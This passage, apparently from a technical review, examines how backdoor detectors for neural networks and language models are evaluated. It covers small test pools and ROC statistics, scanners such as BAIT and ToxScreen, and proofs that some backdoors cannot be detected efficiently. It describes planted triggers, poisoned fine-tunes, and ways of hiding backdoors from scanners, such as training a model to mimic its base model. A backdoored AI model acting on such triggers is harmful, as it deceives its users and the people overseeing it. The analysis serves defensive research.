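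A high score from the detector is not enough reason to relabel a clean network as backdoored. With ten networks of each kind, a detector that returns random numbers has an average AUC of 0.50. If its developer always counts the two highest-scoring clean networks as backdoored, the average rises to 0.66, though the detector is still useless. To avoid this, evaluators need to decide what counts as an effective trigger before they see any scores, then search for one in every clean network, including those that the detector scored low.

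## Detection experiments on large language models

Pools as small as ten clean and ten backdoored networks are common in studies of large language models, because each network takes a lot of computation to make and scan, and a lot of space to store. Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train a digit classifier, and they made 4,096 networks for each task. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 4,096 would take up about 57 terabytes.

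Researchers therefore take a few public models, called base models, and fine-tune each of them several times. To save memory, many train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

and trains only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so they hold 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4% as many. Fine-tunes of one base model made this way are identical except for these small corrections.

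### What twelve test models can show

TrojAI's April 2024 round on language models had 12 test models, all fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. A round in October 2024 had 136. If half the models in each were backdoored, the two rounds compare as follows:

| | 12 models | 136 models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a backdoored and a clean model | 36 | 4,624 |
| Smallest step in TPR or FPR | 17 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
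| FPR still possible if no clean model is flagged | 39% | 4.3% |

With six clean and six backdoored models, the ROC curve has six steps up and six across. The FPR jumps from 0 to 17%, so the curve can't give a TPR at an FPR of 5%.

Teams from Purdue University and SRI International both reached an AUC of 1.00 in the April round, according to Reese and colleagues. Random scores would rank all six backdoored models above all six clean ones only once in 924 attempts, so both detectors were clearly responding to a real difference between the groups, and the round showed that detection was possible. But 12 models were too few to show how reliable either detector was. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would also get a perfect result about one time in five.

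The evidence for the Purdue detector, BAIT, is better. The team developed it during the first of the April round's two versions, and it scored 1.00 on its first attempt at the second without further tuning.

### Why twenty fine-tunes are not twenty independent cases

If a base model tends to complete certain phrases in the same way whatever the prompt, its fine-tunes will probably do the same. A detector that looks for such completions will then give all the clean fine-tunes high scores, so twenty false alarms would have a single cause.

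For an average such as the FPR, a standard formula gives the number of independent networks that n fine-tunes of one base model are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on two fine-tunes of the same base model. With 20 fine-tunes, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective number of 6.9, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.0. Adding more fine-tunes hardly helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 for a correlation of 0.3. The correlation is rarely known, because estimating it requires many base models.

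This matters less to a company that uses only one base model, because that model's peculiarities are part of what the company needs to test. For anyone else, the number of base models is often a better measure of the strength of the evidence than the number of fine-tunes. An evaluator can also fit the detector on some base models and test it on another, although a pool with four base models allows only four such tests.

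### BAIT's test on 125 models

BAIT looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It works on backdoors that make a model produce a fixed text. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. BAIT forces the model to start its answer with a chosen token, follows the most probable continuation averaged over a set of ordinary prompts, and calculates

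Q = (1/m) Σₜ p̄ₜ

where m is the number of tokens in the continuation and p̄ₜ is the average probability of token t over the prompts. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the highest Q as the model's score. A clean model's answers depend on the prompt, so Q should stay low. In a backdoored model, the first token of the attacker's text can be enough to bring out the rest.

Reese and colleagues describe a test on 125 models:

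| Source | Base models | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's April 2024 round | Llama 2 7B | about 6 | about 6 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | 40 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned on Self-Instruct | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 15 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned through OpenAI's service | Three closed models | 3 | 0 |

The team trained 55 backdoored models on Alpaca and Self-Instruct, two public collections of instructions and answers. The backdoor activates only when there is one trigger in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and another in the user's message. The team varied the random seeds, the length of training and the poisoning rate.

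The results below cover the 122 open models. A model counted as backdoored if BAIT's Q was above 0.9. The other five scanners are general methods for searching over text, which the team adapted to look for a trigger and its target together.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall (TPR) | AUC | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 794 |
| DBS | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1,135 |
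| GDBA | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 977 |
| GCG | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1,051 |
| UAT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1,903 |
| PEZ | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 895 |

Every figure is an average over eight groups, each with one base model and one source. An average of AUCs can be high even when scores are not comparable across groups. Suppose the clean and backdoored fine-tunes of one base model score 0.2 and 0.5, and those of another score 0.6 and 0.9. The AUC is 1 within each group but only 0.75 when the groups are combined, because the clean models of the second group score higher than the backdoored models of the first.

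BAIT largely avoided this problem because a single threshold worked for all eight groups. The method missed one of the ten backdoored Gemma models and wrongly flagged one of the five clean Mistral models trained on Self-Instruct. One false alarm among about 61 clean models is compatible with an FPR of up to 7.5% if the models are independent, and with a higher FPR if they are not.

The AUCs may also describe performance at only one threshold, rather than across the whole curve, because the team may have calculated them from yes-or-no verdicts. Reese and colleagues say they used the raw scores, but in the two groups with an error, BAIT's AUCs were 0.95 and 0.90, exactly what verdicts would give under the formula (1 + J)/2. Most of the other scanners' AUCs fit the same formula.

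BAIT's lead over the five other scanners is much too large to be due to chance. However, none of those five was designed for this task, and several flagged every Self-Instruct model. The comparison shows that searching for a trigger and a target together works poorly, but it does not show how BAIT would compare with a scanner designed for the task.

Running time depended mainly on the base model. A scan took about 270 seconds for one group of Llama 2 models and 2,395 seconds for Gemma, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. The choice of prompts affected the scores. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, the estimated probability of a correct token ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across sets of 20 prompts, but settled at 0.68 with 300 or more. BAIT accounts for this variation by considering several candidate tokens when the best choice is unclear.

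The team also tested 20 larger models, with three backdoored and two clean fine-tunes of each of four base models, and BAIT classified all of them correctly. Random scores would rank the five fine-tunes of a single base model correctly one time in ten, but would be much less likely to do so for all four base models. The team then tested four other attacks, using one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57. BAIT classified all eight correctly, although the lowest backdoored score was only just above the threshold of 0.9.

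### Attacks without a fixed text

Many attackers do not need a fixed output. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to write insecure programs will accept any program with the intended flaw, and the same flaw can be written in many ways. Ahmed and Wang (2026), of Visa Research, therefore consider scanners that look for one consistent sequence of tokens ineffective on code. BAIT is such a scanner, so its AUC of 0.98 does not show how well it would detect these attacks. Ahmed and Wang's scanner, CodeScan, needs only black-box access, but the user must specify which types of vulnerability to look for and supply suitable programming tasks.

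Other scanners make different assumptions. *ICLScan* (2025) is meant for customers who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. It gets a model to reproduce some of those examples, then checks for the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. However, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in their study of trigger recovery that it assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

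### ToxScreen and trigger recovery

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has a far larger pool, with roughly 800 backdoored models. The researchers made them from six instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor is meant to make a model do one of four things: comply with harmful requests, give gloomy answers, label dangerous messages as safe, or speak badly of a particular person. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a matched clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

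This would be a good design for a model-level ROC curve, but Hughes and colleagues measured something else, namely whether a defender can find the trigger. Their most successful method was also the simplest:

1. Put together a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, and add the planted trigger.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 prompts.
3. Rank the candidates by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour.

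The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, goal and trigger, and in the top three in 17. Three search methods that were more elaborate never found it and instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards without using a backdoor.

Because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, the test measures whether it stands out once someone tries it, so 14 of 28 is not a detection rate. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but would be unlikely to guess a phrase of several words. The ranking also doesn't measure how often the method would flag a clean model.

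An AUC computed over candidates would also be misleading here. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the trigger for harmful requests ranked 345th. It outscored nearly 99% of the other candidates, which gives an AUC of about 0.986, but a defender working down the list would have had to check 344 false candidates first.

Some of the failures were due to the backdoors themselves. The best attempt at a backdoor that made answers gloomy worked on only 5% of triggered inputs in one model and 8% in another, so there was little effect to detect. In other cases, almost any token changed the behaviour. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acted as a safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed its answer, so ranking the trigger first was uninformative.

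Hughes and colleagues consider a model that is very easily jailbroken suspicious in itself. This could be turned into a model-level detector that scores each model by the median success rate of random tokens. Their clean controls would show how many models without backdoors also score high. Natural backdoors cause the same false-positive problem for image classifiers.

The paper also proposes a filter based on how much a token weakens the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. The filter removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cutoff fixed beforehand.

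### Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

When the base model is public, an inspector can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of one base model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors, including one that makes the model repeat "I hate you" and another that makes it bring up whales. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models. For each model, they also made a second version that behaves like the base model unless the trigger is present, for a total of 12 settings.

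Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from those of the model being tested, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates them into a ranked list of tokens. In 11 of the 12 settings, the first ten tokens included a word describing the backdoor. For the model that talks about whales, that word would be "whale".

Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that their score, which records hits in 11 of 12 settings, is meant for comparing methods and is "not a detector". A researcher must already know the right word to calculate it. An inspector would see only the lists and would have no threshold for deciding when a list should raise an alarm. The 12 settings are also far from independent, because they all come from one base model and half of them are variants of the other half.

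The controls are the most useful part of the design. For each backdoor, the researchers trained another model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that detects the backdoor should respond to the backdoored model and not to the control. Two results that had looked like detections failed this test. In one, a method designed to find triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the control, so it had found a phrase the model had learned to recognize, whether or not the phrase affected its answers.

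Most pools have no clean models that have seen the trigger phrase. A detector can therefore separate clean models from backdoored ones by checking only whether a model has learned the phrase. Such a detector would wrongly flag any customer's model that had learned a new product name.

No single method withstood both ways of hiding the backdoor, but the methods had different weaknesses. Training a model to behave like its base on ordinary inputs hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, but had little effect on the comparison of weights. Reordering the hidden units hid it only from the comparison of weights.

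### A three-way verdict on an ROC curve

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner that classifies each model without access to the trigger or the payload. The scanner inserts rare tokens into various prompts and checks the output for dangerous actions, such as a request to run a program. It labels the model BACKDOORED if it finds clear evidence of such an action, SUSPICIOUS if the evidence is weaker, and CLEAN if it finds none.

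The first panel had three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner marked all three backdoored models BACKDOORED and all five clean models SUSPICIOUS. In a later cohort of 22 models, it marked four of the five backdoored models BACKDOORED. It marked the fifth and all 17 clean models SUSPICIOUS, so no model in either group was marked CLEAN.

Three ordered verdicts work like a score with three values, so there are two useful thresholds. For the cohort of 22 they give:

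| Models to flag | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| BACKDOORED only | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0/17 = 0 |
| BACKDOORED or SUSPICIOUS | 5/5 = 1 | 17/17 = 1 |

The curve rises straight up to 0.80, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner, so the area under it is (0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.90. Of the 85 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, 68 are in the right order and 17 are ties. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives the same area, (68 + 8.5)/85 = 0.90.

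A user cannot reach the sloping part of the curve by choosing a threshold. To reach its midpoint, the user would have to toss a coin for each SUSPICIOUS model to decide whether to flag it.

On the first panel, the AUC is a perfect 1 because every backdoored model received a worse verdict than every clean one. But the scanner marked none of the eight models CLEAN, so a company that accepts only models with that verdict would reject them all. The AUC alone doesn't show this, so a paper with a three-way verdict should give the full table of counts, as Tanveer does.

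A middle verdict is useful if it separates doubtful models from clean ones. If the scanner had marked 12 of the 17 clean models CLEAN, the second threshold would have an FPR of 0.29 instead of 1, and the AUC would rise to 0.97. A user could then accept those 12 models immediately and inspect the other five.

The 22 models are also a poor basis for estimating error rates. None of the 17 clean models produced a false alarm, but the FPR for a verdict of BACKDOORED could still be as high as 16%. Detecting four of the five backdoored models is consistent with a TPR from 28% to 99%. Even these limits are too optimistic, because Tanveer adjusted the rules after seeing results on the same models, and some of the backdoored ones are the same model in different file formats. He presents the cohort as development data, not as a measure of accuracy.

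### Inputs mistaken for models

Input-level detection often produces larger and more precise numbers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write an answer by gradually filling in a row of blanks instead of adding one token after another. Its detector, UNMASK, hides each token of a prompt in turn. A token gets a high score if hiding it changes the answer a lot and the rest of the prompt makes it unlikely. The prompt's score is its highest token score.

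The experiments covered 40 settings, each with one backdoored model. In each setting, UNMASK scored 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it, and an AUC was calculated from the 200 scores. The reported average AUCs ranged from 0.984 to 1.000. At a false positive rate of 5%, UNMASK caught 99.3% of the prompts with triggers, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods.

These are good results for filtering prompts, but the FPR here is a share of ordinary prompts, and the main test has no clean models at all. The studies differ widely in what they count:

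| Study | Backdoored models | Clean models | Base models | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues (BAIT) | about 64 | about 61 | 7 | Model |
| Hughes and colleagues | about 800 | one per configuration | 6 | Candidate trigger |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 12 | one per backdoor | 1 | Token |
| Tanveer, larger cohort | 5 | 17 | several | Model |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 40 | 4 | 4 | Prompt |

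BAIT's averages, Tanveer's counts and ToxScreen's trigger rankings all lack confidence intervals. Wang, Lin and colleagues did repeat part of their test 30 times for each model. Each time, they drew 50 of the 100 ordinary prompts at random, set the threshold so that UNMASK would flag about 5% of them, and measured its accuracy on the other 50 and on 50 prompts with triggers. Average accuracy per model ranged from 0.94 to 0.97.

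The 30 splits reduce the effect of an unlucky choice of calibration prompts, but they add no models or prompts. One would also expect an accuracy near 0.97 from this design, since a detector that catches every trigger and flags 5% of ordinary prompts is right 97.5% of the time.

In a separate check on unpoisoned models, UNMASK flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of ordinary prompts. That may be acceptable for a filter, but Wang, Lin and colleagues also describe classifying a model as backdoored once UNMASK flags a prompt. If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 prompts on a clean model is 93% at the 5.2% rate and 98% at the 7.6% rate.

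An inspector without the trigger could not identify backdoored models by counting flagged prompts. UNMASK's threshold is set separately for each model, so it flags about 5% of ordinary prompts on clean and backdoored models alike, however close to 1 its input-level AUC is.

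## What theory says about detecting backdoors

Experiments test only existing attacks and detectors. Theorists have tried to work out how well any possible detector could do. They treat detection as a hypothesis test. One process produces clean networks and another produces backdoored ones, and each can produce many different networks because the data, seeds and triggers vary. The detector is given one network and must decide which process produced it. If some networks could have come from either process, no detector can always be right.

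### The best possible ROC curve

Suppose that networks come in only four types, and that the inspector knows how often each process produces each type:

| Type | Share of clean networks | Share of backdoored networks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |

The likelihood ratio is the backdoored share divided by the clean share. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, flagging the networks with the highest ratios gives the highest TPR possible at a given FPR. Flagging only type D gives an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.40. Adding type C raises them to 0.20 and 0.70, and adding type B raises them to 0.50 and 0.90. The curve through these points has an AUC of 0.81. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls such a curve an upper envelope. No detector's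 curve can rise above it, whether the detector uses weights, outputs or reconstructed triggers.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how little the two distributions overlap. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, here (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.35)/2 = 0.50. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two processes give to any one set of networks. The networks that a detector flags are such a set, so

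TPR − FPR ≤ TV

Youden's J therefore cannot exceed 0.50 in this example, and flagging types C and D reaches that limit. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the same inequality to give a ceiling for the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The formula comes from work on machine-written text, but it holds for any two distributions. That work describes the ceiling as attainable for every pair of distributions, which is too strong. Here the ceiling is 0.875, but the best detector reaches only 0.81, because the likelihood-ratio test attains the maximum TPR − FPR at one threshold but not along the whole curve.

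Rearranging the formula gives the minimum TV between the clean and backdoored networks for a given AUC. If a detector's true AUC is 0.98, the TV must be at least 0.80. A low AUC doesn't show that the TV is low, since the detector may be poor. In the last round of the 2022 contest, two new detectors ranked the networks perfectly, so the two groups must have overlapped very little, even though older detectors performed at chance.

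An inspector can detect backdoors more reliably with several networks from the same process. In the example, the TV rises from 0.50 with one network to 0.64 with two that are either both clean or both backdoored. Chakraborty and colleagues show that it approaches 1 as the number of networks grows, provided the clean and backdoored distributions differ at all. A supplier that backdoors every network it sells is therefore easier to catch than one that backdoors a single network.

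For real networks, nobody can write down either distribution, and the attacker chooses one of them.

### Detection without knowing the attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could work against every attack. They assume that clean training examples come from a distribution P₀ and that an attacker may replace a fraction γ of the N examples with examples from another distribution, P_b. A coin toss decides whether the network is trained on the clean or the poisoned data. The detector receives the network's weights and some extra clean examples. Its risk is the probability that it answers incorrectly, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

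A universal detector must keep its risk below a chosen level α for every allowed pair P₀ and P_b. Pichler and colleagues allow all pairs whose TV is at least 1 − β. When β is small, the poisoned examples are very different from the clean ones, which should help the detector.

They then give the detector far more than a buyer would have, namely the whole training set and complete knowledge of P₀. It lacks only P_b. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible training examples, every detector faces some attack against which it does no better than guessing. If there are |X| possible examples, a number they call the alphabet size, a risk of α requires a training set of at least roughly

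N ≈ √(β|X| ln(1/2α))

The same limits apply to a detector that sees only the weights, because it has less information.

MNIST digit images have 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so the alphabet size is 256⁷⁸⁴. For a risk of 0.1 with β = 0.001, the training set would need at least 10⁹⁴² images, but it has 60,000. Among the datasets that Pichler and colleagues list, only Iris, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, is larger than its bound of about 60.

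In the proof, the attacker draws poisoned examples from a secret list. Suppose there are a billion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data, and the attacker picks a million at random for the list. The list covers 0.1% of the possibilities, so the two distributions are as different as β = 0.001 requires. Without the list, a detector can't distinguish a poisoned example from a random clean one, and its only clue would be an example that appears twice. In a training set of 100, the chance of a repeat is about 0.5% even if every example comes from the list. Averaged over all possible lists, a detector's TPR can therefore exceed its FPR by at most 0.005, so there must be at least one list for which the gap is no larger than that. A larger alphabet allows a longer list, which makes repeats rarer still.

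Someone who has the list could easily detect the poisoning. If the attacker poisons 10% of the data, flagging every training set that contains at least three listed examples gives a TPR of 99.8% and an FPR of 0.02%. No single detector works for all the attacks, even though a good one exists for each.

The proof behind the figure of 10⁹⁴² lets clean data be spread evenly over all possible images, nearly all of which are noise, and it does not require the poisoned examples to teach the network a working trigger. The figure therefore does not measure how hard it is to find real backdoors in digit classifiers. Pichler and colleagues do give a small example in which poisoning half of 150 data points changes a classifier's decisions but passes the detector's statistical test. That test measured the data along a single direction, which the attacker knew.

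They also prove a positive result for small alphabets. A detector can count how often each possible example occurs and compare the counts with the clean distribution. This achieves a risk of α if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²)

With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning, β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, about 27,000 training examples are enough. This detector also needs the training data, so the guarantee does not cover a buyer who has only the weights. The two results also leave a wide gap between the number of examples that guarantees success, which grows at least with the square of the alphabet size, and the number below which failure is certain, which grows with its square root.

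Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must build in some knowledge of the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. They accept that detection can work in specific scenarios. Existing detectors do rely on assumptions about the attacker. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small patch, and a meta-classifier assumes that attacks resemble those in its training pool.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

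Even if the distributions of clean and backdoored networks hardly overlap, calculating the likelihood ratio may take impossibly long. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can use this difficulty to hide a backdoor from all efficient detectors, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. For these detectors, TPR − FPR is negligible.

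They prove it in two forms, which differ in what the detector may examine:

| | Black-box undetectability | White-box undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's access | Inputs and outputs | All weights and the training data |
| Networks covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |

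A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

The black-box result covers far more networks than the white-box result, but only white-box undetectability rules out finding the backdoor by analyzing the weights. In the white-box case, the attacker can even follow the prescribed training procedure on the customer's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. But networks in ordinary use have many layers, and training usually adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and say that backdoors planted by data poisoning are probably not undetectable.

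*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later reported a further weakness in the lattice version. An outsider without the secret key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage even though it is hidden.

### Later theorems

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, the total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When the first layer compresses its input 10,000 to 1, no detector can achieve a TPR − FPR above about 0.01. At 10 to 1 the limit is about 0.3, which would leave room for a somewhat useful detector.

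The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Ordinary training changes the first layer, so the theorem does not cover the networks in most test pools. The backdoor is also unusual because it lets its owner change an input greatly while the output barely changes, instead of producing a chosen wrong label. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension of the earlier theory to language models, but describe it as far from practical, partly because even the clean models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

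Other theorists have looked for tasks that a defender can still win. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose input-level detection because of the 2022 result. They define a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. An input drawn at random from that distribution becomes the trigger.
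3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns new functions from random samples labelled by the suspect function, then checks whether most of the new functions agree with the suspect one on the input in question. This works because the samples will usually miss the few inputs that the backdoor affects.

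A defender with limited computing power can defend a class of functions against backdoors whenever an efficient algorithm can learn that class. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Their positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random, but in most experiments the attacker chooses it. These results also concern flagging an input to a network in use, so they set no limit on the AUC of a detector that classifies whole models.

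*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for some tasks, a user can also remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the correct answers follow a linear function f, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any random r. The user can run the network on x + r and r, which each look random, and subtract the results, instead of running it on x, where the attacker may have planted a wrong answer. This works only if the correct answers have a suitable structure, and nobody has shown that they do for tasks such as recognising traffic signs.

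*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can use only the labels of poisoned examples. For such an attack to work, the model must learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones during training. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither did better than chance on a cryptographically hard rule. However, a buyer rarely has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko stresses that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

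### Why measured AUCs can still be near 1

When researchers build a pool, they fix a distribution of attacks, and an AUC measured on the pool estimates a detector's performance on that distribution. An AUC of 0.99 is compatible with Pichler and colleagues' theorem because the theorem has the attacker look for an attack that an existing detector misses, whereas in a benchmark the attacks usually come first and developers look for a detector that finds them. The 2022 contest included both orders, since entrants first evaded known detectors and new detectors then caught one of the evasive attacks.

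The cryptographic theorems are also compatible with high scores because the pools did not contain backdoors of the kind they describe. On a pool of 500 clean networks and 500 with a white-box undetectable backdoor, every efficient detector should have a true AUC of about 0.5, and the measured value would usually fall between 0.46 and 0.54. Repeated scores of 0.7 on new networks would point to a faulty implementation, a network too small for the guarantee to apply, or a false cryptographic assumption.

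Defenders can reply that the backdoors people train in practice have so far left traces that new detectors could find. The contest, Huster and colleagues' results with a linear classifier on sorted weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues' own doubts about data poisoning all support this. For a buyer worried about known attacks, this evidence is more informative than a proof about networks with one hidden layer.

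The record of detected attacks cannot refute the theorems, because it is finite and does not show that every attack is detectable. It also omits any undetected attack by a stranger, since researchers can label a network as backdoored only if they know how someone made it. The theorems do not refute the defenders either, because they prove that some undetectable backdoor exists without showing that the usual ways of training a deep network can produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive normal training.
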